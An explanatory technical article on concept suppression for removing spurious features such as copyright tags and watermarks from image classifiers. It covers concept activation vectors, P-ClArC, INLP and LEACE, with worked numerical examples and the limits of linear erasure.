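# Concept suppression: removing spurious features from image classifiers

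## Spurious features and how a classifier represents them

An image classifier assigns each picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "horse" or "car". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which learn the task from labelled example images. Training favours whatever predicts the label in those examples, which may include things unrelated to the object. A spurious feature is one that goes with a class in the training data but does not make an image belong to it, such as a photographer's watermark, snow in the background, or pen marks around a skin lesion. If the trained classifier uses a spurious feature, that feature is called a shortcut. Concept suppression is a family of methods for removing a shortcut from a trained classifier. These methods find how the numbers computed inside the network encode the unwanted feature, then block the part that encodes it.

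### The horse and the copyright tag

PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs with 20 object classes, contains a well-documented shortcut. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) compared a deep neural network with a Fisher vector model, an older technique that summarises small image patches statistically and passes the summary to a linear classifier. On horses, the two had similar average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks pictures of the class above all others. The network scored 81.60% and the Fisher vector model 80.45%. The paper then used heatmaps to show how much each region of a picture contributed to the decision. The network's heat lay on the horse, while almost all of the Fisher vector model's lay on a copyright tag in the bottom left corner.

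Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, edited pictures to confirm the suspicion that the Fisher vector model relied on a copyright tag to recognize horses. About a fifth of the horse photographs carried such a tag. Cutting the tag out of a horse picture made the model miss the horse, and pasting it onto a picture of a sports car made the model classify the picture as a horse. Removing the tag from the horse picture hardly changed the network's output. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the tags were in the benchmark because its makers had collected the pictures automatically from Flickr, where horse pictures very often bore a copyright mark.

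The test score could not reveal the shortcut, because the test photographs came from the same source as the training photographs and carried the same tags. The tags went unnoticed for almost a decade. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, point out that test images often contain the same spurious correlations as the training images, so accuracy stays high until someone uses the classifier elsewhere.

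Researchers call a classifier that gets the right answer by relying on a spurious feature a "Clever Hans" predictor. Hans was a horse in Berlin that became famous in the early 1900s because it could supposedly do sums. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2020) recounts that in 1907 the horse was found to be getting its answers from the examiner's body language.

The model that failed on horses was not a neural network, but neural networks are no safer in general. The network that passed the horse test recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding at the edges of the picture, which for aeroplanes was mostly plain blue sky. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) found that networks trained on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, use a Chinese watermark as a cue for the class "carton". This cue is hard to notice for a different reason. None of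 the carton images in ImageNet's validation set has the watermark, so a standard network, ResNet-50, gets only 48% of them right, but a single class barely affects its overall accuracy of 76%.

### Representations and directions

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and computes another list, which it passes on. The representation of an image is the list, or vector, that one chosen layer computes for it. The layers up to and including that one form the feature extractor, which turns pixels into the representation. The remaining layers form the head, which turns the representation into a class. The head receives no other information about the image, so if a copyright tag influences the predicted class, the representation must carry some trace of the tag, which suppression tries to remove.

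The classifier can be cut at different layers. Delzer and Bender write that the usual choice is a deep layer, often the last one before the output, because deep layers tend to separate high-level concepts, though an earlier layer may represent some concepts better.

A representation of 512 numbers is a point in a space of 512 dimensions. A concept corresponds to a direction in that space if adding the concept to an image moves its point by roughly the same distance and direction, whatever else the image shows. Suppose a layer has only two numbers, a tag always adds 3 to the first and 4 to the second, and the head outputs "horse" whenever the two numbers sum to more than 4.

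| Image | Representation | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse, no tag | (4, −3) | 1 | not a horse |
| Horse with tag | (7, 1) | 8 | horse |
| Car, no tag | (−4, 3) | −1 | not a horse |
| Car with tag | (−1, 7) | 6 | horse |

This reproduces the failure on PASCAL VOC. The tag's concept direction is the arrow (3, 4), and neither number alone represents the tag, because both change with it. Real networks seem to spread concepts across many numbers in a similar way. In *Mark My Words*, Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023) examined 20 networks trained on ImageNet and found that a sizeable share of the numbers in the layer before the output distinguish pictures with a Chinese watermark from those without.

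Suppression holds the representation at a fixed value along the concept direction, normally a value typical of images without the concept, and leaves the rest unchanged. Researchers estimate the concept direction from example images and call the estimate a concept activation vector (CAV). In the invented layer, suppression removes the tag's effect exactly. The tagged car drops back to a sum of −1, and the head no longer classifies it as a horse. But the tagged horse drops back to 1, and the head now misses it too. The representation still separates horses from cars, and a head with its cutoff at 0 would classify all four images correctly. This head's cutoff is 4, so removing the bad cue does not by itself make the head use a good one.

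The example is also simpler than many real cases because the tag's direction is at right angles to the difference between horses and cars. In a trained network, the two may overlap. This overlap, called entanglement, is one of the main ways suppression goes wrong.

### Groups and their accuracies

Measuring a shortcut's effect requires counting the images on which it helps separately from those on which it misleads the classifier. A group is all the images of one class that have the spurious feature, or all those of one class that lack it, so two classes and one spurious feature give four groups. The table below shows made-up results for 2,000 test photographs, in which 95% of the horse photographs and 5% of the car photographs carry a tag.

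| | With tag | Without tag |
|---|---|---|
| Horse | 931 of 950 correct (98%) | 40 of 50 correct (80%) |
| Car | 10 of 50 correct (20%) | 931 of 950 correct (98%) |

Overall, the classifier gets 1,912 of 2,000 photographs right, or 95.6%. The average accuracy over the groups, which counts each group equally, is (98 + 80 + 20 + 98) / 4 = 74%. The worst group accuracy is 20%, for cars with a tag. The overall accuracy is high only because the misleading combinations are rare in the test set, as they were in training.

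Measured gaps between overall and worst-group accuracy can be nearly as wide. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa et al., 2019) introduced Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto backgrounds of water or land, with waterbirds mostly on water. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. On new images, a network with standard training was 97.3% accurate overall and 60.0% accurate in its worst group. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the task was to tell blond from dark hair, and gender was the spurious feature. The figures there were 94.8% and 41.1%. Both networks were at least 99.9% accurate in every group on the training images, so they had in effect memorised the rare cases without learning anything from them that carried over to new images.

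"Average" accuracy means different things in different papers. Sagawa and colleagues calculate it over all test images, while Delzer and Bender average over groups, as in the 74% above. Worst group accuracy has a more consistent meaning and remains the usual headline number; *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) uses it as the primary metric. However, the worst group is often tiny, and in a group of 50, one photograph changes the accuracy by two percentage points.

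### Ways to deal with a shortcut

The most obvious remedy is to change the data. One can delete every tagged image and retrain, but, as Anders and colleagues note, this also discards any useful content in those images, and the original training may have been very expensive. Researchers have recently preferred to edit the images, for example by replacing the background or painting out the watermark. Often a generative model makes the edits and a second model checks that the object is still intact. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, tested a fully automatic version. It outperformed standard training on five of six benchmarks but did less well than exact edits, which are possible only when researchers composed the images themselves.

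Another remedy keeps the same images and retrains the classifier with group labels, which record the group each image belongs to. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) minimises the error in whichever group currently does worst, rather than the average error. It needs a group label for every training image and a way to limit memorisation. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues got a worst-group accuracy of 41.1% from Group DRO with ordinary settings, no better than standard training, and 86.7% with a much stronger penalty on large weights.

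Last-layer reweighting, best known in the form of deep feature reweighting (DFR), takes less compute because it retrains only the final layer. It does this on a small set of images in which all groups are equally large. The method assumes that the feature extractor has already learned the right features and that only the final layer needs correcting, because it gives the shortcut too much weight. The smallest group limits the size of the balanced set, so the method can run short of images in datasets where the shortcut is strongest.

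Concept suppression intervenes inside the trained model. In the version that Anders and colleagues proposed, an extra step between the feature extractor and the head holds the concept direction fixed, and the rest of the network is unchanged. The method is attractive because it may require no retraining, and if the head does need adjusting (as in the two-number example), one can retrain it alone. Delzer and Bender warn against retraining the feature extractor too, because the network may then encode the shortcut along a new direction that the extra step does not affect.

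The method requires example images with and without the concept, preferably all from one class, since otherwise the estimated direction will mix features of the horse with those of the tag. A representative sample is enough, so the whole training set doesn't need to be labelled. The method also requires access to a layer of the network, which rules out classifiers offered only as an online service.

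Someone must decide that the concept is spurious, because statistics cannot settle this. Following earlier theoretical work, Alavi stresses that two different causal accounts can fit the same training data perfectly and still imply different answers about which feature will stay predictive on other data. Software can help with the search. Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped heatmaps by similarity, and the copyright tags formed their own clusters, but a person still had to judge that a copyright tag should not be used to identify a horse.

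### What a test has to show

A claim that suppression has worked is really three claims, and evidence for one of them may say little about the others.

The shortcut must no longer drive predictions. The direct check, which Lapuschkin and colleagues used, is to add the tag to an image or remove it and see whether the prediction changes. Measuring accuracy in the groups where the shortcut misleads the classifier is less direct, but it works when nobody can edit the images cleanly.

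The classifier must also still do its real task, because a classifier that answers "car" for every image would also be unaffected by copyright tags. A network that has lost one shortcut may also rely on another. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) criticises the usual evaluations because they mainly show that a model avoids one known shortcut, not that it uses meaningful features. Li and colleagues observed the problem across many existing remedies and named it after the game Whac-A-Mole. Alavi explains it with a picture that contains two spurious features, one that misleads and one that happens to point to the right class. If the helpful feature outweighs the misleading one, removing it makes the classifier misclassify a picture it used to get right.

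Finally, suppression must not harm clean images. This matters more for suppression than for the other remedies because the extra step acts on every image, tagged or not. Anders and colleagues assume that the representations of images without the concept barely vary along its direction, so fixing the value along that direction changes them very little. If this assumption fails, the classifier loses accuracy on images that never contained the concept, or on images for which it was a valid cue. For example, printed text is a spurious cue for a horse but a valid one for the ImageNet class "book jacket".

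Worst group accuracy does not always reflect such damage. Suppose that suppression raises accuracy on the tagged cars in the table from 20% to 84% and lowers it on the untagged cars from 98% to 90%. Worst group accuracy rises from 20% to 80%, and average group accuracy rises from 74% to 88%. But the classifier gets 76 more untagged cars wrong, and its overall accuracy falls from 95.6% to 93.4%. Whether that is a good trade depends on how often tagged cars appear where the classifier will be used.

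## How a concept direction is estimated and projected out

In the two-number layer described above, the tag always moved an image by (3, 4). In a trained network nobody knows the corresponding direction, so researchers estimate it from example images and then project it out. Any error in the estimate carries over into the projection.

### Estimating the direction

Every method starts by collecting images with the concept and images without it, running them through the network up to the chosen layer, and recording their representations. Each image also gets a label t, which is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if absent.

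The traditional estimate, which Been Kim and colleagues proposed in 2018, comes from a linear classifier that learns to tell the two sets apart. The classifier computes a score hᵀx + c, where x is the representation, h is a list of weights and c is a constant. To compute hᵀx, multiply each number in x by its weight and add up the results. A positive score means the classifier predicts that the concept is present. The points with a score of exactly zero form a flat boundary between the two sets. The vector h is normal (perpendicular) to that boundary and serves as the CAV. Most researchers use a linear support vector machine (SVM), which makes the gap on either side of the boundary as wide as possible.

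Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, call this a filter-based CAV and propose a pattern-based CAV instead. The pattern-based version turns the regression round and predicts each number in the representation from the label. The solution is

v = cov(x, t) / var(t)

where cov(x, t) lists the covariance of each number in x with the label, and var(t) is the variance of the label. Covariance is the average product of two quantities' deviations from their means, so it is positive for a number that tends to be higher when the concept is present.

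For a concept that is either present or absent, the pattern-based CAV is the difference between two means. Let p be the share of images with the concept, μ₊ their mean representation, and μ₋ the mean representation of the others. Then cov(x, t) = p(1 − p)(μ₊ − μ₋) and var(t) = p(1 − p), so v = μ₊ − μ₋.

A detector's weights and the difference of means can point in quite different directions, because the weights are chosen to detect the concept, while the difference of means estimates how the concept changes the representation. Suppose a watermark adds 1 to the first of two numbers and nothing to the second, so the true direction is (1, 0), and both numbers increase with the picture's brightness. The second number then indicates how much of the first is due to brightness, so a good detector subtracts some of the second from the first. If each number has a variance of 0.6 and their covariance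 is 0.5, the best weights are (1, −0.83), which is 40 degrees off the true direction. The subtraction reduces the variance of the score from 0.60 to 0.18 without weakening the watermark's contribution. The difference of means is still (1, 0), because average brightness is the same in the images with and without the watermark.

Pahde and colleagues prove that this kind of noise tilts the weights in logistic regression (another common linear classifier) and in SVMs that separate the two sets perfectly. "Noise" here means everything in the picture unrelated to the concept.

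Differences in scale cause a similar problem. Suppose a concept's direction and a logistic regression's weights are both (1, 1), and we then multiply the first number by 10 in every image. The concept direction becomes (10, 1). A tenth of the original weight on the first number now produces the same score, so the classifier's weights become (0.1, 1). The two vectors were parallel and are now 79 degrees apart. Rescaling all the numbers to a common range helps, but Pahde and colleagues note that people computing CAVs commonly skip this step.

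*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) describes a further weakness of SVMs. If the two sets are separable, the boundary depends only on the points at their outer edges. Two datasets with the same outline therefore give the same CAV, even if most of their points lie in quite different places.

The difference of means uses every point, but a few extreme images can pull a mean away from most of its set. Haghighatkhah and colleagues also tried the Tukey median, a central point chosen so that any flat cut through it leaves as many points as possible on each side. It resists outliers and has a theoretical guarantee, but it takes so much computation in hundreds of dimensions that they recommend the mean in practice.

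A filter-based CAV is still better for deciding whether an image contains a concept, but suppression depends on how accurate the direction is. When Pahde and colleagues planted concepts whose true direction they could measure, the pattern-based CAV was closer to that direction than the filter-based one.

### Why the examples should come from one class

The difference of means cancels only features that are equally common in both sets. If the examples come from several classes, the difference therefore mixes features of the horse with those of the tag.

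The size of this error is easy to calculate for the two-number layer. There the tag adds (3, 4), and horses differ from cars by (8, −6). In the 2,000 test photographs, horses make up 95% of the tagged pictures and 5% of the untagged ones, a gap of 0.9. The difference of means over all 2,000 is therefore

(3, 4) + 0.9 × (8, −6) = (10.2, −1.4)

This estimate is 61 degrees away from the tag's true direction and only 29 degrees away from the difference between horses and cars, so projecting it out would remove more of that difference than of the tag. Using only horses gives (7, 1) − (4, −3) = (3, 4), which is the tag's true direction.

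Restricting the examples to one class removes only the imbalance between classes. Tagged horses may still differ from untagged ones in other ways, for instance if the photographers who add copyright tags prefer show jumping. Pairs of images that differ only in the concept avoid this. In *Reactive Model Correction*, Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024) took 1,000 clean images from the classes associated with each concept and pasted the concept onto them. But a green box pasted onto pictures of birds sometimes hid the beak, so the measured difference included a missing beak. Bareeva and colleagues relied on the large number of pairs to dilute such effects. The approach also requires a concept that someone can paste in convincingly, which is easier for a watermark than for snow.

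### Projecting the direction out

Projective class artifact compensation (P-ClArC) is the method that Anders and colleagues inserted between the feature extractor and the head. It replaces each representation x with

h(x) = (I − vvᵀ)x + vvᵀz

In this formula v is the CAV, rescaled to length 1, and z is the reference point, the mean representation of images without the concept. I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. The matrix vvᵀ keeps only the part of a vector that lies along v. The formula thus removes the part of x that lies along v and puts the corresponding part of z in its place. An equivalent form is

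h(x) = x − v(vᵀx − vᵀz)

Multiplying both sides by vᵀ and using vᵀv = 1 gives vᵀh(x) = vᵀz for every image, as intended. Components at right angles to v don't change. The CAV is rescaled to length 1 because a CAV of length 2 would make the correction four times too large.

Without z, the projection would set the value along v to zero, which may not be typical of any image. With z, the projection leaves the average clean image unchanged, but it alters other clean images unless they have the same value along v. Bareeva and colleagues state that this method assumes that adding the concept to an image raises its value along v, and that all other concepts lie at right angles to v. They add that real networks rarely satisfy these conditions.

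Anders and colleagues also consider using the mean of all images in the affected class, whether or not they contain the concept, as the reference point z. This moves the decision boundary closer to the midpoint between the classes, but it also changes the scores of clean images. If z is instead the mean of images with the concept, the same formula adds the concept. They use this in a companion method, augmentative class artifact compensation (A-ClArC), which adds the concept to randomly chosen training images of all classes and then retrains the later layers, so that the concept is no longer associated with any one class.

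If the head is a single linear layer, P-ClArC is equivalent to editing the head's weights. A linear head computes wᵀx + b. Substituting h(x) for x gives

wᵀh(x) + b = wᵀ(I − vvᵀ)x + wᵀvvᵀz + b

which is again a linear head, with

w′ = (I − vvᵀ)w

b′ = b + wᵀvvᵀz

The new weights w′ are the old ones minus their part along v, so the head no longer responds to that direction. The new constant b′ includes what the direction used to contribute for an average clean image. The corrected classifier stores w′ and b′ in place of w and b, so it runs as fast as the original. In a classifier with many classes, the same change applies to each class's weights. If the head has several layers, the change applies to the first, provided that layer begins with a linear step.

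Subtracting the old score from the new one shows how much P-ClArC alters the score of any single image:

change in score = −(wᵀv)(vᵀx − vᵀz)

The change is large if the head relies heavily on the direction and the image lies far from the reference point along it.

### A worked example

Suppose a layer outputs two numbers, and a head with weights w = (1, 2) and constant b = 0 assigns class A if the score is positive and class B otherwise. The first number is 1 for class A and −1 for class B. The second is 0 unless the image has a watermark, which adds 2. The reference point is z = (1, 0), the layer's output for a clean class-A image. The table shows the scores before suppression and after suppressing either the correct direction, v = (0, 1), or a tilted estimate of it, v = (0.6, 0.8).

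| Image | Representation | No suppression | v = (0, 1) | v = (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, clean | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A, watermark | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 | 1.48 |
| B, clean | (−1, 0) | −1 | −1 | 1.64 |
| B, watermark | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 | 2.12 |

Without suppression, the head misclassifies only the class-B image with a watermark, which scores −1 + 2 × 2 = 3 and is therefore labeled A. Projecting out the correct direction turns (−1, 2) into (−1, 0), which scores −1 and is correctly labeled B. The projection doesn't change either clean image. The equivalent head has w′ = (1, 0) and b′ = 0, so it uses only the first number, which separates the classes.

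With the tilted estimate, the watermarked class-B image has a value of 0.6 × (−1) + 0.8 × 2 = 1 along v, and the reference point has a value of 0.6. The head's weight along v is 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2, so the score falls by only 2.2 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.88, from 3 to 2.12, and the image stays in the wrong class.

The result is worse for the clean class-B image, which the head classified correctly before the projection and now misclassifies. The image has no watermark, but its value along v is −0.6, which is 1.2 below the reference point. The projection raises this value to 0.6, so the score rises by 2.2 × 1.2 = 2.64, from −1 to 1.64. The equivalent head has w′ = (−0.32, 0.24) and b′ = 1.32. Its weight on the first number is now negative, so looking like class A counts slightly against class A, and the large constant puts all four images in class A.

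The 37-degree tilt can arise from an ordinary imbalance between the classes. Suppose someone computes the difference of means from both classes together, and class A accounts for seven-eighths of the watermarked images but only one-eighth of the clean ones. The difference is (0, 2) + 0.75 × (2, 0) = (1.5, 2), which rescales to unit length as (0.6, 0.8).

### Several concepts, and the choice of layer

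A dataset may contain several spurious concepts at once. Applying P-ClArC once for each is safe only if their CAVs are at right angles to one another. Otherwise each projection can disturb the value that the one before it has just fixed. Bareeva and colleagues therefore treat all of them together. They put the CAVs side by side as the columns of a matrix V, take z as the mean of images that contain none of the concepts, and use

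h(x) = x − V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ(x − z)

The formula gives the point p closest to x that has the same value as z along every CAV, meaning Vᵀ(p − z) = 0. Lagrange multipliers show that p must differ from x by a combination of the CAVs, so p = x − Vλ. Substituting this into the condition gives λ = (VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ(x − z), which yields the formula. The factor (VᵀV)⁻¹ corrects for overlap between the CAVs, which simply adding the separate projections would count twice. With a single CAV of length 1, this factor equals 1 and the formula reduces to P-ClArC. Each additional concept fixes one more dimension of the representation, along with anything else the network encodes there.

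This method assumes a layer in which the concept has a clear direction. Early layers tend to represent colours and edges, and later ones objects such as plasters on skin. Anders and colleagues looked for suitable layers in VGG-16, a standard image network. For three ImageNet classes, they computed heatmaps at various depths and measured how clearly groups of similar heatmaps separated. The groups were most distinct at the input for "laptop", which had near-identical product pictures, and for "mountain bike", which had pictures with a grey border and a watermark. They were most distinct at an intermediate layer for "swimming trunks", where the suspicious group showed men's bare upper bodies. Anders and colleagues concluded that more complex concepts separate best in deeper layers. Three classes are weak evidence for a general rule, but the conclusion fits what is known about the order in which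 networks build up features.

Researchers usually project out the concept at a deep layer. Bareeva and colleagues did so after the last convolutional layer in every network they tested, and Pahde and colleagues worked at or near the same point. Projecting this late also helps because a linear head is much less able than several nonlinear layers to reconstruct the concept from traces that may lie outside the chosen direction.

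### Removing directions until none is left

P-ClArC removes one direction per concept, which does not guarantee that the concept is gone. Researchers working on text have developed methods that aim to guarantee this, mostly to remove gender from the numerical representations of words. The same mathematics applies to images because it uses only vectors and labels.

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP). The nullspace of a linear classifier is the set of vectors to which its weights give a score of zero. The algorithm runs as follows:

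1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept from the representations.
2. Project the representations onto the classifier's nullspace, so that they no longer vary along its weights.
3. Train a new classifier on the projected representations, and repeat until no classifier does better than always guessing the more common label.
4. Combine all the directions found into a single projection.

Each round is equivalent to P-ClArC with a filter-based CAV and a reference point of zero. One round is rarely enough, because a tilted CAV leaves part of the concept in place. In the brightness example, projecting out (1, −0.83) instead of (1, 0) leaves 64% of the distance between the two means, which the next classifier can detect.

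Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on word representations that a linear SVM could classify as male or female with 100% accuracy. After 35 rounds, accuracy fell to 49.3%, about chance. However, each round removes one dimension when the concept is binary, and the 35 removed dimensions may contain much besides gender.

Haghighatkhah and colleagues found that the extra rounds were largely unnecessary. They repeated the experiments with a single projection along the difference of means, which they call Mean Projection. This stopped linear classifiers from recognising gender, while INLP needed 10 to 15 projections, and it disturbed the neighbourhoods of words less. INLP scored better on some measures of word similarity and bias, but they obtained the same improvements by adding random projections to Mean Projection, which suggests that those gains had little to do with gender.

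### LEACE

*LEACE* (least-squares concept erasure, 2023) explains why a single projection can suffice. It considers a concept erased when no linear predictor of the concept can achieve a lower average loss than the best constant guess, under any convex loss. Convex losses include squared error and cross-entropy, the loss that most classifiers minimise in training. Representations that meet this definition are called "linearly guarded".

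The paper proves that representations are linearly guarded if and only if every component has zero covariance with the concept label. For a yes-or-no concept, this is equivalent to images with and without the concept having the same mean representation.

One half of the proof uses the fact that a linear predictor's average output for a set of images equals its output for the set's mean. If both sets have the same mean, the predictor gives both the same average output. Under a convex loss, variation around that average cannot lower the average loss, so a constant guess does at least as well. The other half shows that if the means differ, a predictor can beat the constant guess under cross-entropy by giving a small weight to the direction between the means.

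If an edit has the form r(x) = Px + b, where P is a matrix, the covariance of the edited representation with the label is P cov(x, t). The edit therefore succeeds exactly when P cov(x, t) is zero. Because cov(x, t) points in the same direction as the pattern-based CAV, Mean Projection and P-ClArC with a pattern-based CAV both satisfy this condition, at least on the images used to compute the CAV. P-ClArC with a tilted filter-based CAV does not satisfy it.

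Many matrices satisfy the condition. LEACE chooses the edit that changes the representations least, measured by the average squared distance between old and new:

r(x) = x − W⁺QW(x − μ)

Here μ is the mean of all representations. W is a whitening matrix, which rescales and rotates the representations so that they vary equally in all directions, and W⁺ undoes this. Q is the projection onto the concept direction after whitening. LEACE whitens the representation, finds the part along the concept direction, converts that part back to the original scale and subtracts it from the original representation.

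For a yes-or-no concept, the formula can be written in terms of the two kinds of CAV. Let d be the difference of means and Σ the covariance matrix of the representations, which records how each pair of numbers varies together. Let f = Σ⁻¹d, which points in the same direction as the weights of an ordinary least-squares classifier. Then

r(x) = x − d · fᵀ(x − μ) / fᵀd

LEACE uses the filter f to measure how much of the concept an image seems to contain, then moves the image's representation along the pattern d to remove that amount. P-ClArC uses the same vector for both steps. Apart from the reference point, the two methods are the same when the numbers in the representation are uncorrelated and have equal variances, because f and d are then parallel. *MidSteer* (2026) similarly proves that removing a concept from a generative model by "steering", which subtracts a concept vector inside the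 model, is equivalent to LEACE when the data has mean zero and an identity covariance matrix.

An example from *LEACE* shows how its method differs from an orthogonal projection. The first number in a representation and the concept label are each 1 or −1, chosen independently at random, and the second number is their sum. All information about the concept is in the second number, so an orthogonal projection like P-ClArC sets that number to zero, with an average squared change of 2. LEACE replaces it with a copy of the first number, with an average squared change of 1. Both erase the concept, but a head that reads only the second number would receive only zeros after the orthogonal projection, while after LEACE it would still receive the useful part, which is the first number.

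Experiments on language models gave similar results. *LEACE* reports removing information about parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from every layer of a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters. The model's prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE, and to 3.24 with an orthogonal projection that removes the same covariance. In another language model, BERT, 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions without fully removing part-of-speech information, while LEACE removed 17 dimensions.

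LEACE also has disadvantages. It requires a covariance matrix, which a small set of examples can only estimate roughly. For a layer with 512 numbers, this matrix has 131,328 distinct entries, while a difference of means has 512. LEACE can also lengthen a representation, which an orthogonal projection with a reference point of zero never does. In some language models, this made the numbers grow until the calculation failed, and blending LEACE with an orthogonal projection fixed the problem. Finally, LEACE uses the mean of all images as its reference point, so it shifts clean images towards tagged ones, though only slightly if the concept is rare. Using the mean of clean images instead would not affect the guarantee, since adding a constant leaves covariances unchanged.

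### What the guarantee covers

The abstract of *LEACE* says the method "provably prevents all linear classifiers from detecting a concept", which is too strong if read literally. Suppose the representation after erasure is a single number, which is 0 for every clean image, 1 for 90% of tagged images and −9 for the other 10%. The mean is 0 for both groups, so the representation is linearly guarded. But a linear classifier that labels an image as tagged when the number exceeds 0.5 is right 95% of the time if half the images are tagged.

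The theorem still holds, because it concerns average convex loss rather than accuracy. Under a convex loss, the predictor's penalty on the few images at −9 is so large that a constant guess has a lower average loss. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the same point about AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen tagged image gets a higher score than an untagged one, which is 90% in this example. Equal means also do not ensure guarding as Ravfogel and colleagues and Haghighatkhah and colleagues define it, because their definitions use accuracy. The example does not show how often real representations are this lopsided. In the tests on gender described above, equal means did bring linear accuracy down to roughly chance.

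A more practical concern is that nonlinear classifiers may still detect the concept. If a number is 0 for clean images and 1 or −1, equally often, for tagged ones, no linear score separates the two groups well. The absolute value separates them perfectly, and a head with one hidden layer can compute it. After the 35 rounds of INLP that had reduced linear classifiers to guessing, a small neural network still recovered the gender of words with 85.0% accuracy. After Mean Projection, its accuracy was 81.6%. The guarantee is therefore most useful just before a linear head. For earlier layers, *LEACE* proposes erasing the concept at every layer in turn, starting with the first, because each edit changes what the later layers receive. The paper also conjectures that hiding a concept from every nonlinear classifier destroys other information, unless one knows in detail how the data arose.

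For spurious features, the most important limitation is that the guarantee applies to the dataset as a whole. In the pictures of horses and cars, perfectly removing the tag's direction (3, 4) leaves horses and cars as different as before. A linear classifier can still predict the tag with 95% accuracy by recognising horses, because 95% of horses have one. This removal therefore fails the standard of linear guarding, even though the head can no longer respond to the tag itself.

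Satisfying the standard on the same pictures requires projecting out the pooled difference of means, (10.2, −1.4), instead. This makes the tag unpredictable in the theorem's sense, but pasting a tag onto a picture still moves its representation by 4.4 units, compared with 5 before. The distance between horses and cars also falls from 10 to 4.9. Removing a shortcut requires making the classifier ignore the concept, which is a different goal from making the concept unpredictable across a biased dataset.

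The mismatch also appears in text. *LEACE* tests a classifier that predicts people's professions from short biographies after gender is erased from their representations. Erasure lowered accuracy only from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the gap between women and men in how often the classifier identified their profession correctly shrank from 0.198 to 0.084. Retraining the classifier on the erased representations raised accuracy to 78.1% but widened the gap to 0.158. The method erased gender across all biographies together, so differences between men and women could remain within a single profession.

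One answer is to impose the condition within each class. Ravfogel and colleagues did this in a refined version of INLP by training each round's classifier on examples from one randomly chosen class. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* distinguishes guarding over the whole dataset from guarding within each class. It also discusses SPLINCE, a variant that satisfies the condition over the whole dataset while preserving the covariance between the representation and the task label. P-ClArC with a pattern-based CAV from one class meets the within-class condition for that class, and for the others too if the concept shifts their representations in the same direction.

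## Why projection can miss the concept or damage the task

As the previous section showed, a direction estimated from a biased dataset can include information the task needs, so projecting it out damages the classifier. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, argue that this happens even under conditions that should make the concept easy to isolate.

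### Why a concept detector uses task features

Their argument concerns probes, classifiers that learn to detect a concept from a representation. The previous section called the weights of a linear probe a filter-based CAV. Kumar and colleagues assume that the feature extractor is fixed and that the representation splits cleanly into two blocks of numbers, one for the concept and one for the task. They also assume that a linear probe can detect the concept with 100% accuracy from the concept block alone, so using the task block can't make it more accurate.

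The probe still uses the task block if one more condition holds: among the examples nearest its boundary, the task features also separate those with the concept from those without it. Like an SVM, the probe maximises its margin, the distance from the boundary to these nearest examples. Giving the task features a little weight moves these examples away from the boundary. Other examples may move closer, but they started farther away. The margin therefore grows, so training favours a probe that uses both concept and task features.

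Suppose the first of two numbers is positive for horses and negative for cars, and the second is positive if there is a copyright tag.

| Image | Representation | After projecting out (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Horse, faint tag | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Car, no tag, cluttered corner | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| Car, bold tag | (−1, 3) | (−2, 2) |
| Horse, no tag, empty corner | (1, −3) | (2, −2) |

The second number detects the tag perfectly, with a margin of 1. A probe with weights (1, 1) also detects it perfectly, with a margin of 1.41, the largest possible. Training an SVM therefore produces (1, 1), which is 45 degrees from the tag's true direction.

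Before the projection, a head that used only the first number would have classified all four images correctly. Afterwards, the horse with a faint tag and the car with a cluttered corner have the same representation, so no head can distinguish them. Tagged horses and untagged cars are also the common cases in a biased dataset. The old head now depends on the tag as well. Its equivalent weights are (0.5, −0.5), so a stronger tag lowers the score for "horse".

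INLP alternates between training a probe and projecting out its weights. It would continue here because a new probe can still detect the tag in the last two images. Its second projection would remove the only remaining direction and turn every image into (0, 0).

Kumar and colleagues prove a general version of this result. The first projection either mixes the two blocks or damages the task block alone, and later projections cannot repair the damage. Each further round shrinks the representation, and enough rounds can destroy it. In their experiments on real data, representations shrank but did not vanish, possibly because they also contained features unrelated to the concept.

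### Tests on classifiers that ignored the concept

To test the theory without its assumptions, Kumar and colleagues built classifiers that had no reason to use the concept, because every training example had the same value of it. Removing the concept should leave such a "clean" classifier unchanged. They used four text datasets:

- In MultiNLI, the task was to tell whether one sentence contradicts another, and the concept was the presence of negation words.
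- In Twitter-PAN16, the task was to tell whether a tweet mentions another user, and the concept was the author's gender.
- In Twitter-AAE, the task was to tell whether a tweet is positive or negative, and the concept was the author's race.
- In a set of 1,000 artificial sentences, the task was to spot number words, and the concept was sentence length.

They varied the share of examples in which the concept and task labels agreed, from 50% (no correlation) upwards. On the artificial sentences, INLP eventually reduced task accuracy to chance (50%) at every level of correlation, and sooner when the correlation was stronger. On MultiNLI, accuracy fell to chance whenever there was any correlation, and on the two Twitter datasets it fell below 60%. Retraining the head after every round led to a similar drop.

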